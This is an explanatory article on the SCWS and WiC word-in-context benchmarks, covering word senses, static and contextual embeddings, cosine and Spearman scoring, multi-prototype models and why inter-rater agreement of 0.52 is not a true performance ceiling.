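# Word-in-context benchmarks: what SCWS and WiC show about how language models represent word meaning

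## Word senses, word vectors and how the two are compared

A word-in-context benchmark is a dataset for testing whether a language model captures what a word means in a particular sentence. Most common words have more than one meaning, and people usually pick the right one from the surrounding text without noticing. Language models represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the benchmarks test whether those numbers change when the meaning does. Two English datasets have usually been used for this. Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012) introduced the Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset (SCWS) in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*. It tests how well a model can judge the similarity of two words in the sentences where they occur. The Word-in-Context dataset (WiC), which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) introduced in *WiC*,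 tests whether a model can tell if one word has the same meaning in two sentences.

### Homonymy, polysemy and WordNet

Linguists use "homonymy" for meanings that share a form but are unrelated in the minds of present-day speakers, such as the "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river. In polysemy, a word has different senses that are clearly related. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, wrote short sentences for three such senses of "newspaper", in which a newspaper can fire its editor (an organisation), lie on the kitchen table (an object) or fail to be interesting (the content). A word can show both homonymy and polysemy. The financial "bank" is an institution and also the building where it does business, and neither sense is related to rivers. Some writers use "polysemy" more broadly. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word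 Senses and WordNet*, an appendix to their standard textbook, apply it to every kind of sense ambiguity, including homonymy.

Polysemy is much more common than homonymy. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, cite an estimate that about 7% of English words are homonyms and about 84% are polysemous. They also explain why the two can't be cleanly separated. One criterion is shared origin, but "flour" and "flower" come from the same French word and hardly any speaker now connects them. The other criterion is whether people feel that the meanings are related, which is a matter of degree.

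It is just as hard to say when two uses of a word count as two senses. A traditional test joins both uses in one sentence and checks whether the result sounds odd. "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds odd, which suggests that "serve" has two senses. But the test can give different results for the same word. In Trott and Bergen's example, using "paint" for both a portrait and stripes on a road sounds odd in some joint sentences and natural in others.

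Haber and Poesio measured this middle ground by showing people pairs of sentences containing the same noun and having them compare its meanings on a slider from "completely different meaning" to "completely the same". On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs that used the noun in the same sense averaged 0.89, those that used it in different but related senses averaged 0.73, and those that used it with unrelated meanings averaged 0.17. A benchmark that accepts only "same" or "different" has to give the pairs with related senses one of those two labels.

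Dataset builders mostly leave that decision to WordNet, a lexical database of English that lists the senses of each word. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning. "Chump", "fool", "patsy", "sucker" and one sense of "mark" share a synset for a person who is easy to take advantage of. The two unrelated meanings of "bank" belong to separate synsets. Each synset has a short definition and often an example sentence. WordNet divides meanings finely, giving the noun "bass" eight senses, with separate entries for a man who sings the lowest part and for his voice.

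### From one vector per word to one vector per occurrence

Word vectors are based on the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with counts from Wikipedia. Near "cherry", "pie" occurs 442 times and "computer" twice. Near "digital", "pie" occurs 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times. A word's vector is a list of such counts, one for each possible neighbour. It places the word at a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "strawberry" is close to "cherry" and far from "digital". Later methods use the same principle but learn shorter vectors of a few hundred numbers, usually called embeddings.

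A static embedding gives each word a single vector, the same in every sentence. The vector for "bank" therefore combines contexts about loans with contexts about rivers. Combining senses this way also distorts the vectors of other words. *PolyLM*, a 2021 paper on sense embeddings, gives the example of "left" and "wrong", whose vectors end up too close together because each word resembles a different sense of "right".

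Multi-prototype embeddings give each word several vectors, one for each sense or cluster of uses. Huang and colleagues built theirs from the raw text of Wikipedia. For every occurrence of a word, they averaged the vectors of the five words on either side, giving rarer words more weight, and sorted these averages into ten clusters. Then they relabelled each occurrence by its cluster, as if "bank 1" and "bank 2" were separate words, and trained a vector for each. The nearest neighbours of one "bank" were "corporation", "insurance" and "company", and those of another were "shore", "coast" and "direction". Every word gets ten clusters however many senses it has, which is an obvious weakness. Having several vectors also means deciding at test time which one applies in a given sentence. To compare two words, Huang and colleagues averaged the similarities over all pairs of their clusters, weighting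 each pair by how well its clusters fitted the words' contexts.

A contextual embedding is a vector that the model computes for each occurrence of a word, based on the surrounding text, so the model does not choose from a list of senses. Nearly all current language models produce these vectors with a transformer, a kind of neural network.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. At this point "bank" has the same vector everywhere, apart from information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant the other tokens are to each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. The layer adds this sum to the token's own vector, runs the result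 through a small feedforward network, and adds the network's output too. In "we sat by the pond and watched ducks climb the bank", attention can therefore add information from "pond" to the vector for "bank". A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. BERT, the model used in many experiments on SCWS and WiC, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers in its base version, and 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers in its large version.

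To get a single vector for a word from such a model, an experimenter therefore has to choose which hidden states to use. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, describe two common choices, the hidden state at the last layer and the average over the last four. If the tokenizer splits the word into pieces, such as "seagull" into "sea" and "gull", each layer has a hidden state for each piece, and the experimenter also has to combine these. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados averaged them. Such splits were frequent, since in about 22% of WiC test pairs at least one target word (the word whose meaning is being judged) was not in BERT's vocabulary as a whole word.

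The direction in which a model processes text also matters. BERT's attention covers the text on both sides of a word, while GPT models read from left to right, so a hidden state in them depends only on the text up to that point. Haber and Poesio had to drop GPT-2 from their analysis for this reason. All their sentences began with "The" and the target word, so GPT-2 produced identical vectors for every sense of "newspaper", regardless of how well it handles word meaning.

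### Turning vectors into a score

A model may give a word different vectors in different sentences without separating the word's senses. *Shades of meaning*, a 2023 study of ambiguous words, found that the contextual vectors of homonyms and polysemous words spread more widely than those of unambiguous words, but notes that this spread alone does not prove that distant vectors stand for different meanings. Showing that requires human judgements to compare with the vectors, and a measure of how close two vectors are.

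The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Here m is the number of dimensions and ‖**u**‖ is the length of **u**, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

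Where people have rated the pairs on a scale, as in SCWS, the usual score is the Spearman correlation between ratings and cosines. It compares two rankings. Sort the n pairs once by human rating and once by cosine, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of pair i. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means that the two orders are the same, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that they are largely unrelated.

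When the human judgements are yes or no, as in WiC, a threshold classifier labels a pair "same meaning" if the cosine between the two word vectors exceeds a cut-off. The score is the percentage of pairs labelled correctly. The cut-off has no natural value, because contextual vectors tend to have high cosines even for unrelated words, so the experimenter tunes it on labelled pairs outside the test set.

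An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows both methods at work. Take three uses of "bank":

- *deposit*: "She deposited the cheque at the bank", with vector (4, 3)
- *corner*: "The bank on the corner has a new roof", with vector (3, 4)
- *canoe*: "They dragged the canoe up the bank", with vector (0, 5)

Every vector has length 5, so each cosine is a sum of products divided by 25. For *deposit* and *corner* that is (4·3 + 3·4)/25 = 0.96. Suppose people have rated the pairs from 0 to 10:

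| Pair | Cosine | Rank by cosine | Human rating | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deposit, corner | 0.96 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| corner, canoe | 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| deposit, canoe | 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The rank differences are 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 6·2/(3·8) = 0.5. The correlation is below 1 only because the cosines put two pairs in the opposite order from people's ratings, although people found those pairs almost equally dissimilar. The cosine of 0.80 for a building and a riverside does not itself lower ρ, because Spearman correlation depends only on order.

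If a labeller marks the three pairs in the table "same", "different" and "different", in that order, a cut-off of 0.9 gets all three right. The vectors that gave a middling correlation now give 100% accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier wrongly labels *corner* and *canoe* "same". If the labeller counts an institution and its building as separate senses, the first label changes to "different" and the cut-off of 0.9 gets only two pairs right, although the model has not changed.

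Measured cosines are compressed in a similar way. When Haber and Poesio summed BERT Large's last four layers, the mean cosine was 0.88 for the same sense, 0.84 for related senses and 0.64 for unrelated meanings. The corresponding human averages were 0.89, 0.73 and 0.17, so the cosines put the three groups in the right order but much too close together.

The remaining method is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property from frozen vectors. "Frozen" means that training the probe does not change the language model, a condition that Iyyer (2024) includes in the definition of probing in *Probing / interpretability*, a set of university course slides. For WiC, the probe takes the target word's two vectors as input and learns to classify the pair as "same" or "different". Its score is its accuracy on pairs that were not used in training. Unlike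 cosine, a probe can learn to give some dimensions more weight than others.

### Three questions behind one number

These methods are not interchangeable, since they bear on different questions about a model.

A probe can test whether the vectors contain sense information at all. Suppose that the sign of the second coordinate marks the sense of "bank", positive for money and negative for rivers, while the first coordinate is large and tracks something irrelevant. Then a money use at (10, 1) and a river use at (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, while two money uses at (10, 1) and (2, 1) have a cosine of only 0.93. Cosine rates the pair with different senses as more similar, but a probe that reads the second coordinate never makes a mistake. A probe that fails is harder to interpret. On WiC, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados trained a small network on BERT Large's vectors and got 57.4% accuracy, where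 guessing gives 50%. A tuned cosine cut-off on the same vectors reached 63.8%. The vectors evidently contained the information, and Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados suspected that their training set of 5,428 pairs was too small for the network to find it.

Correlations with cosines and threshold classifiers test whether word sense shows in the plain distances between vectors. This is a stricter requirement than being detectable by a probe, because the sense has to make up a good part of the whole difference between two vectors. It matters in practice for anyone who searches or clusters text by cosine. A probe might still do better on vectors that score low on these tests.

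Cosines and probes cannot show whether a model uses the information in a word's vector. In the sentence about the ducks, a transformer predicting the next words can draw on "pond" directly through attention, and it might never use what the vector for "bank" contains about rivers. To find out, an experimenter has to change the hidden state of "bank", for instance by moving it towards the financial sense, and see whether the model's output changes. Interpretability researchers call this a causal intervention, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists it separately from probing. SCWS and WiC can supply the sentences for such an experiment, but their standard scores involve no intervention.

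## The Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset

Before 2012, researchers mostly tested word vectors on pairs of words that people had rated for similarity without seeing either word in a sentence. The standard collection was WordSim-353, which has 353 pairs of nouns, each with 13 to 16 ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating is 7.25 for "cup" and "drink" and 1.92 for "cup" and "substance".

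Huang and colleagues objected that when raters judge words without context, nobody can tell which meaning they had in mind. Their example was "bat", which has different meanings in "he swings the baseball bat" and "the bat flies". A rater who sees "bat" on its own may think of either meaning or both. Without a sentence, a model with several vectors per word also has no basis for choosing among them.

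Before SCWS, Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, raised the correlation on WordSim-353 from 0.53 with one vector per word to 0.77 with many. To test the vectors on words in sentences, they had to recruit raters to choose between near-synonyms proposed by two models. For "cell" in a sentence about a prisoner, the single-vector model proposed "protein" and theirs proposed "incarcerated". Raters preferred the multi-prototype suggestions when a word appeared in one of its less common senses, but showed no significant preference when it appeared in its most common one. Testing a new model this way requires recruiting raters again, which a reusable set of rated sentence pairs avoids.

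### Choosing words, partners and sentences

Huang and colleagues chose the material for SCWS automatically, in three steps, and brought in people only for the ratings.

The dataset began with a varied list of words, grouped by frequency in Wikipedia (the top 2,000, the next 3,000 and the 5,000 after that), number of possible parts of speech (counting only noun, verb and adjective), and number of WordNet synsets (up to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 20, and above 20). At most 15 words were sampled from each of the 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. The list could therefore include words with dozens of senses as well as words with one or two. The spread of frequencies also turned out to matter, because a word's frequency affects its cosine similarities.

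To find a partner for each word, Huang and colleagues then picked one of the word's synsets at random and collected the words that WordNet links to it. These were more general terms (hypernyms, as "tree" is for "oak"), more specific terms (hyponyms), wholes, parts, and attributes, such as "weight" for "heavy". They drew the partner at random from this collection and tried to make two pairs for each word this way. For words with more than five synsets, the partner could also be the same word in a different synset.

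The published description seems to leave something out. Thirty-six groups of at most 15 words contain at most 540 words, and even three pairs for each word would give only 1,620 pairs, but the finished dataset has 2,003.

In the third step, they looked for a Wikipedia sentence for each word in a pair. They took all the sentences containing the word and used a part-of-speech tagger (a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on) to drop those where the word had the wrong part of speech. They also dropped a sentence if the article around it contained none of the words that WordNet links to the chosen synset. They then picked one of the remaining sentences at random.

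This filter can accept a sentence that uses the word in the wrong sense, because part of speech cannot separate two noun senses and the related word can occur anywhere in the article. For example, if the intended sense of "bank" is the sloping ground beside a river and "slope" is one of the related words, the filter would accept a sentence about the bank that paid for a ski resort's lifts, as long as the article mentioned a slope elsewhere. Huang and colleagues describe no manual check that would catch such errors.

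One of their published examples, the pair "bank" and "money", looks like a miss of this kind. WordNet would link "money" only to a financial synset of "bank", but the sentence for "bank" begins "Located downtown along the east bank of the Des Moines River". The sentence for "money" is about money laundering. Presumably the article about the riverside location mentioned something financial elsewhere.

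Such errors don't invalidate the ratings, because the raters judged the sentences and not the synsets. *MUSE* (2017), a later paper on sense vectors, reports an average rating of 2.5 out of 10 for this pair, which is reasonable for a riverbank and money. The errors matter more for anyone who treats the chosen synsets as sense labels. They also mean that a pair meant to contrast two senses of one word may show the same sense twice.

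### The ratings and the make-up of the dataset

Huang and colleagues collected ten ratings per pair through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose ten because earlier research had found that the combined ratings of ten non-experts come very close to those of experts. They admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. If a worker skipped a rating or entered a number outside the scale, they discarded everything that worker had submitted.

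These rules catch obvious carelessness, but a worker who typed plausible numbers at random would pass both. Reisinger and Mooney had been stricter in their Mechanical Turk study. They included questions with known answers, such as picking out a true synonym, and removed raters who got fewer than half of them right. Huang and colleagues mention no such questions, and agreement between SCWS raters later proved low. Researchers who use the dataset normally average the ten ratings before comparing them with a model's similarities.

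The 2,003 pairs contain 1,712 different words and divide by part of speech as follows:

| Parts of speech | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| noun and noun | 1,328 | 66% |
| verb and verb | 399 | 20% |
| verb and noun | 140 | 7% |
| adjective and adjective | 97 | 5% |
| noun and adjective | 30 | 1.5% |
| verb and adjective | 9 | 0.4% |

WordSim-353 had only nouns. SCWS added verbs and adjectives, but noun pairs still dominate the overall score. The smallest part-of-speech groups have too few pairs to support much of a conclusion on their own. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), a paper on sense vectors from transformer models, lists results by part of speech for several earlier systems. One of them, ARES, has a correlation of 0.68 on the whole dataset and 0.88 on the 30 pairs of a noun and an adjective. A handful of changed ranks among those 30 pairs could remove much of that difference.

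In 241 of the pairs, or 12%, the target word is the same on both sides. One has "pack" in a sentence about someone "getting ready to pack his bags" and in another about a "pack of zombies". A static embedding gives every such pair a cosine of 1. These pairs come closest to a direct test of whether a model separates senses. But a model that had learned only to distinguish verbs from nouns could tell these two uses of "pack" apart, because the first is a verb and the second is a noun.

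### How Huang and colleagues' model compares two words

Huang and colleagues introduced the dataset in the same paper as the model they wanted to test with it. They first trained one vector of 50 numbers per word, using a neural network that learns to recognise the correct last word of a short passage. Part of the network's score for a ten-word sequence comes from the words in order, and part comes from a weighted average of the vectors of all the words in the document. For example, in "he walks to the bank", the words before "bank" give little evidence that it is the correct ending, but "river" and "shore" elsewhere in the document make it likelier.

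During training, the last word is swapped for other words w from the vocabulary, giving altered sequences s_w. The network incurs a penalty unless the true sequence scores higher than the altered one by at least 1:

C(s, d) = Σ_w max(0, 1 − g(s, d) + g(s_w, d))

Training adjusts the network and the word vectors together to reduce this penalty.

The next stage replaces each word's single vector with ten by clustering the word's contexts with spherical k-means. This method assigns each context to the cluster centre with the highest cosine similarity to it, moves each centre to the average direction of its contexts, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Each cluster then gets its own trained vector, called a prototype.

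Two words with ten prototypes each have 100 cosines between them. Reisinger and Mooney had proposed several ways of reducing these to one number. The simplest, AvgSim, is a plain average:

AvgSim(w, w′) = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(μᵢ(w), μⱼ(w′))

Here K is the number of prototypes per word, μᵢ(w) is the i-th prototype of w, and d is a similarity measure such as cosine. Both sums run from 1 to K. The sentences play no part in this formula. AvgSimC brings them in by weighting each prototype according to how well it fits the context, c for the first word and c′ for the second:

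AvgSimC(w, w′) = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(c, w, i) p(c′, w′, j) d(μᵢ(w), μⱼ(w′))

Huang and colleagues call p(c, w, i) the likelihood that w belongs to cluster i in context c. In practice they used the inverse of the distance between the context and the cluster's centre, so nearer clusters get more weight.

To see how the measures differ, suppose "bank" has just two prototypes, one for money and one for rivers. In a sentence about a loan their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and in a sentence about a canoe they are 0.1 and 0.9. The similarity is 1 between a prototype and itself, and 0.2 between the two prototypes. The weighted sum then has four terms:

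| Prototype in the loan sentence | Prototype in the canoe sentence | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | money | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.090 |
| money | river | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
| river | money | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| river | river | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.090 |

The products add up to 0.344. For the same pair, a static vector gives 1.0 and AvgSim gives (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.6. If a second sentence about a loan replaces the canoe sentence, the weighted sum rises to 0.856, but the other two scores don't change.

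The printed formula for AvgSimC also divides by K², which is 4 here, so the two weighted sums become 0.086 and 0.214. As long as K is the same for every word, this doesn't change the ranking of the similarities, so the results stay the same. The factor comes from Reisinger and Mooney, whose weights were similarities between contexts and clusters and did not have to add up to 1. When the weights are probabilities, the weighted sum is already an average, so the division is unnecessary.

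The factor can change the ranking when words have different numbers of prototypes. Bartunov, Kondrashkin and colleagues (2015), in *Breaking Sticks and Ambiguities with Adaptive Skip-gram*, print it as 1/(K₁K₂) for a model that learns how many prototypes each word needs. If applied as printed, it would divide the sum by 4 for two words with two prototypes each and by 25 for two words with five each, pushing the second pair down the ranking regardless of meaning. If they computed their scores this way, the factor may have lowered their model's correlation.

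### The first results

Huang and colleagues compared their vectors with those of an earlier neural model by Collobert and Weston, which learns only from nearby words, and with tf-idf vectors. Tf-idf vectors are lists of neighbour counts, like those for "cherry" and "digital" described earlier, but with less weight on neighbours that many words share. The "pruned" version keeps only the 200 largest entries in each vector. Papers on SCWS usually multiply the Spearman correlation by 100, so 65.7 means ρ = 0.657.

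| Model | Measure | Uses the sentences? | ρ × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collobert and Weston | one vector | no | 57.0 |
| Huang's model | one vector | no | 58.6 |
| Huang's model | AvgSim | no | 62.8 |
| Huang's model | AvgSimC | yes | 65.7 |
| tf-idf | one vector | no | 26.3 |
| pruned tf-idf | one vector | no | 62.5 |
| pruned tf-idf | AvgSim | no | 60.4 |
| pruned tf-idf | AvgSimC | yes | 60.5 |

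The model with several vectors per word and access to the sentences scores best, as Huang and colleagues had hoped. Going from one vector to AvgSim, which ignores the sentences, adds 4.2 points, and taking the context into account adds another 2.9. More than half of the gain therefore doesn't come from picking the sense that fits the sentence. Averaging over many vectors might give a steadier estimate of how similar two words are in general, and later experiments with randomly assigned senses supported this explanation.

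The pruned tf-idf vectors pose the same problem. With one vector per word and no context, they score within 0.3 points of AvgSim, and splitting them into prototypes lowers their score. Huang and colleagues suggested that these vectors are more affected by noise and clustering mistakes. They had also chosen the cut-off of 200 entries by testing values on SCWS itself, which favours this baseline. Even allowing for that, a method that only counts neighbouring words and ignores the sentences came within 3.2 points of the best model.

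### Claims of progress from 2014 to 2017

SCWS soon became the usual test for multi-prototype embeddings. As late as 2017, Fadaee, Bisazza and Monz wrote in *Learning Topic-Sensitive Word Representations* that they knew of no other similarity dataset that gave the words a context.

Most of the new models extended skip-gram, which learns a static vector for each word by training it to predict nearby words. In *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2014) clustered the contexts and trained the vectors at the same time, whereas Huang and colleagues had done these in separate steps. The new model, MSSG, had three vectors for each of the roughly 6,000 words that had multiple vectors in Huang's model. MSSG scored 69.3 with AvgSimC, which Neelakantan and colleagues reported as a new state of the art.

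Part of that improvement came from longer vectors. MSSG scored 69.3 with 300 numbers per vector and 66.9 with 50, the length Huang and colleagues used when they scored 65.7. Ordinary skip-gram, which has one vector per word, scored 65.2 with 300 numbers and 63.4 with 50.

*De-Conflated Semantic Representations* (2016) made a stronger claim for its method, which splits existing word vectors into one vector per meaning. The method outperformed the other sense vectors on SCWS, with a score that *LMMS Reloaded* gives as 71.5, and the paper says this result "proves the effectiveness" of the method in capturing specific meanings. A high correlation on SCWS does not prove this much, because models without any sense vectors had also done well.

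The models compare very differently depending on the measure. Besides AvgSimC, many of the papers report MaxSimC (also called localSim), which selects the best-fitting prototype for each word and takes the cosine between the two. For the loan and canoe sentences, it gives 0.2. The table combines scores collected in *MUSE* with the skip-gram baseline. It includes MSSG, Bartunov and colleagues' AdaGram, and Li and Jurafsky's (2015) model from *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*. Li and Jurafsky's model can add a new sense for a word during training. *MUSE* is also the name of a model that learns to select senses by trial and reward.

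| Model | AvgSimC | MaxSimC |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's model, 2012 | 65.7 | 26.1 |
| MSSG, 2014 | 69.3 | 60.1 |
| Li and Jurafsky's model, 2015 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| AdaGram, 2015 | 61.2 | 53.8 |
| MUSE, 2017 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| skip-gram, one vector of 300 numbers | 65.2 | 65.2 |

When Huang's model is limited to one prototype per word, its score drops from 65.7 to 26.1, far below the 58.6 of its single-vector version. Either the individual prototypes were poor or the model often selected the wrong one, and averaging over all 100 prototype pairs hid the problem. Later models scored much higher on MaxSimC but hardly any higher on AvgSimC. *MUSE* argues that MaxSimC is closer to practical use, since a text-processing system normally needs one vector for each word in its input. On MaxSimC, MSSG and AdaGram were worse than plain skip-gram, and the best model beat skip-gram by 2.7 points.

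Another weakness of AvgSimC is that a model can score well even if its prototypes do not correspond to distinct meanings. Clustering often produces several vectors for one meaning. When *Real Multi-Sense or Pseudo Multi-Sense* (2017) merged these duplicates, MaxSimC improved significantly but AvgSimC stayed about the same.

Differences of a few points between papers are also hard to attribute to the handling of senses, because the papers used different training set-ups. Fadaee and colleagues retrained MSSG and a skip-gram baseline on the same Wikipedia text with the same settings. MSSG scored 0.61 and skip-gram 0.59 with 300 numbers per vector, and 0.64 and 0.62 with 600. The advantage of having several vectors per word shrank to about two points, and neither model reached the 0.69 originally reported for MSSG.

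Li and Jurafsky found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of training text. On 1.1 billion words of Wikipedia, ordinary skip-gram scored 64.6 and their multi-sense vectors scored 67.0. On a collection of 120 billion words, the scores were 66.4 and 69.7, so skip-gram gained 1.8 points from more text alone.

Li and Jurafsky also tested whether the gains on SCWS carried over to practical tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, finding names in text and judging whether a review is positive. In tagging, replacing ordinary vectors of 50 numbers with sense-specific ones of the same length raised accuracy from 92.5% to 93.8%, but ordinary vectors of 100 numbers reached 94.0%. Sense vectors helped with some tasks, though longer ordinary vectors often matched them. Li and Jurafsky recommended testing embeddings in real applications as well as against human similarity ratings.

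By 2018 scores on SCWS had levelled off at around 70. *BCWS* (2018), which introduces a bilingual counterpart to SCWS, points out that this was already above the agreement between human raters. Bartunov and colleagues had already trained a skip-gram model with a single 900-dimensional vector per word and got 68.4, less than a point below MSSG's record. Since that model cannot distinguish senses at all, they concluded that SCWS may be "of limited use" for evaluating models designed to distinguish them.

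## Why models that ignore context score well on the Stanford dataset

Static embeddings score almost as well on SCWS as the best multi-prototype models, even though they represent a word the same way in every sentence. This is mostly because the similarity of many word pairs depends little on context. People will rate "oak" and "tree" as similar in almost any two sentences, and "oak" and "lawyer" as dissimilar, so a model that has learned only how words relate in general can put many pairs in roughly the right order.

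Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados raised this objection when they proposed WiC as a replacement for SCWS. They tested Google's widely used static word2vec embeddings, trained on news text, and measured a correlation of 0.65. Huang and colleagues had reached 0.657 with a model that used ten vectors per word and had access to the sentences.

Only 12% of the pairs contain the same word twice. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found that the share falls to 8% if the two uses must also have the same part of speech. A part-of-speech tagger could therefore tell the uses apart in about a third of the same-word pairs.

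A static embedding gives every same-word pair a cosine of 1, so these pairs all tie at the top of its ranking. People rated them 6.8 on average, against 3.6 for the dataset as a whole, so the different-word pairs must average about 3.2 or 3.3. Ranking all the same-word pairs first therefore matches the human ratings fairly well, even though the embedding ignores context.

A researcher could instead compute the correlation on the 241 same-word pairs alone. A static embedding can't rank these pairs, so a model has to use the context to score above zero. But with so few pairs, a correlation of around 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.05, too large to separate models that differ by a few points.

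### Is 0.52 a human ceiling?

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados also point to low agreement among the human raters. The Spearman correlation between two raters averaged 0.35. When they compared each rater with the average of the others, the mean correlation was 0.52. They took 0.52 as an upper bound for human-level performance, which word2vec "can easily surpass".

Later dataset papers, including *BCWS*, repeated the figure. *CoSimLex* (Armendariz, Purver and colleagues, 2019) also cited the contrast between 0.52 and word2vec's 0.65 as a sign that something was wrong with the Stanford dataset.

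Treating agreement between raters as a limit on model performance was common practice. *Card-660* (2018), a paper on rare words that Pilehvar co-wrote, describes this agreement as "generally accepted as the upper bound for machine performance". *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) still compares single raters with the aggregate to estimate the highest correlation a model can achieve. It adds that models may exceed this bound because it is only an estimate.

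A model can exceed 0.52 for a more basic reason. That figure describes how well one person's ratings predict the average of nine others, and one person's ratings are noisy. A model need not have this noise. Researchers also compare the model with the mean of ten ratings, in which much of the individual noise has cancelled out.

The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of psychological tests, gives an estimate of the real ceiling. The calculation below does not come from any of these papers, but it needs only their figure of 0.35. Suppose that rater j's rating of pair i is

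Xᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢ is the average rating that an unlimited number of similar raters would give the pair, and eᵢⱼ is an error that is independent from rater to rater. If the ratings are scaled so that one rater's ratings have a variance of 1, the correlation r between two raters equals the variance of T, because their ratings share only T. With r = 0.35, T has a variance of 0.35 and the error has a variance of 0.65.

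Averaging k raters leaves T unchanged and divides the error variance by k. For ten raters the error variance falls to 0.065. The reliability of the mean is the share of its variance that comes from T:

Rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R₁₀ = 3.5 / 4.15 ≈ 0.84

A model that predicted T perfectly would have a correlation of √R₁₀, or about 0.92, with the mean of the ten ratings. On these assumptions, word2vec's 0.65 is far below that ceiling.

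Under the same assumptions, the correlation between one rater and the other nine should be √(r × R₉) = √(0.35 × 0.83) ≈ 0.54. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados measured 0.52 and used it as a ceiling, but ratings that produce about that correlation would still allow a model to reach 0.92.

Another way to read a model's score is to ask how many people it would take to match it. If a new group of m similar raters rated all the pairs, the expected correlation between their average and the existing mean of ten would be √(Rₘ × R₁₀):

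| New raters averaged together | Expected correlation with the mean of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| unlimited | 0.92 |

Word2vec does about as well as two raters, and the best multi-prototype scores, between 0.69 and 0.72, correspond to two or three raters. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recruited new raters to measure this kind of equivalence directly. GPT-4's ratings of the relatedness of ambiguous words in context had a correlation of 0.80 with the published average ratings. The correlation for individual people averaged 0.78, and the average of two people's ratings had a higher correlation than GPT-4's.

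### How far to trust the calculation

The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, which is only roughly true. Mechanical Turk workers differ in how careful they are and how they use a ten-point scale, and different workers probably rated different pairs. The formula also applies to linear correlations, whereas the SCWS figures are rank correlations. But 0.54 and 0.52 are close, which suggests that neither problem is large.

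A much bigger set of ratings supports this. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) analysed fluency ratings that about 80 people gave to 140 recordings of spoken English. The rank correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.39, not much higher than on SCWS. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the consensus, and the measured value was 0.62. A model's theoretical maximum correlation with the average of about 80 raters was 0.99.

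The general point is well established outside research on word meaning. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the same square-root limit for computer-graded essays and shows that agreement between two human graders can understate it. In the noisiest of Uto's simulations, the two graders agreed with each other at 0.48, while a model that knew the true scores agreed with their average at 0.80. (Uto used quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement measure that behaves much like a correlation in this setting.)

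*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) compares models with individual annotators. Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators who made noisy yes-or-no judgements, then trained a simple classifier on those judgements. The classifier's average score against the annotators was 0.67 on F1, a common accuracy measure, while the annotators' average score against each other was 0.58. The classifier did worse than the annotators in some simulations, mainly when it lacked information that they had used. Richie and colleagues say that in word similarity research, the mistaken belief that models cannot exceed human agreement led researchers to abandon usable datasets and pay for new ratings once models had matched human agreement on the old ones.

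*How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020), a study of how natural sentences sound, had already reported two human benchmarks. One compares a single rater with the rest, and the other compares half the raters with the other half. The paper interprets the first as people working alone and the second as people working together. For SCWS, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.73 between two groups of five raters, so the half-against-half benchmark would already put word2vec below human performance.

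### What remains of the criticism

Since 0.52 is not a ceiling, a score above it does not show that a model has exceeded what the ratings can measure. Noise in the ratings also cannot explain why scores levelled off at around 0.70, because it would allow much higher scores. The word2vec result still holds because it does not depend on a ceiling. Word2vec cannot use the sentences but gets 0.65, so a score of 0.65 or 0.70 on the whole dataset is little evidence that a model separates senses.

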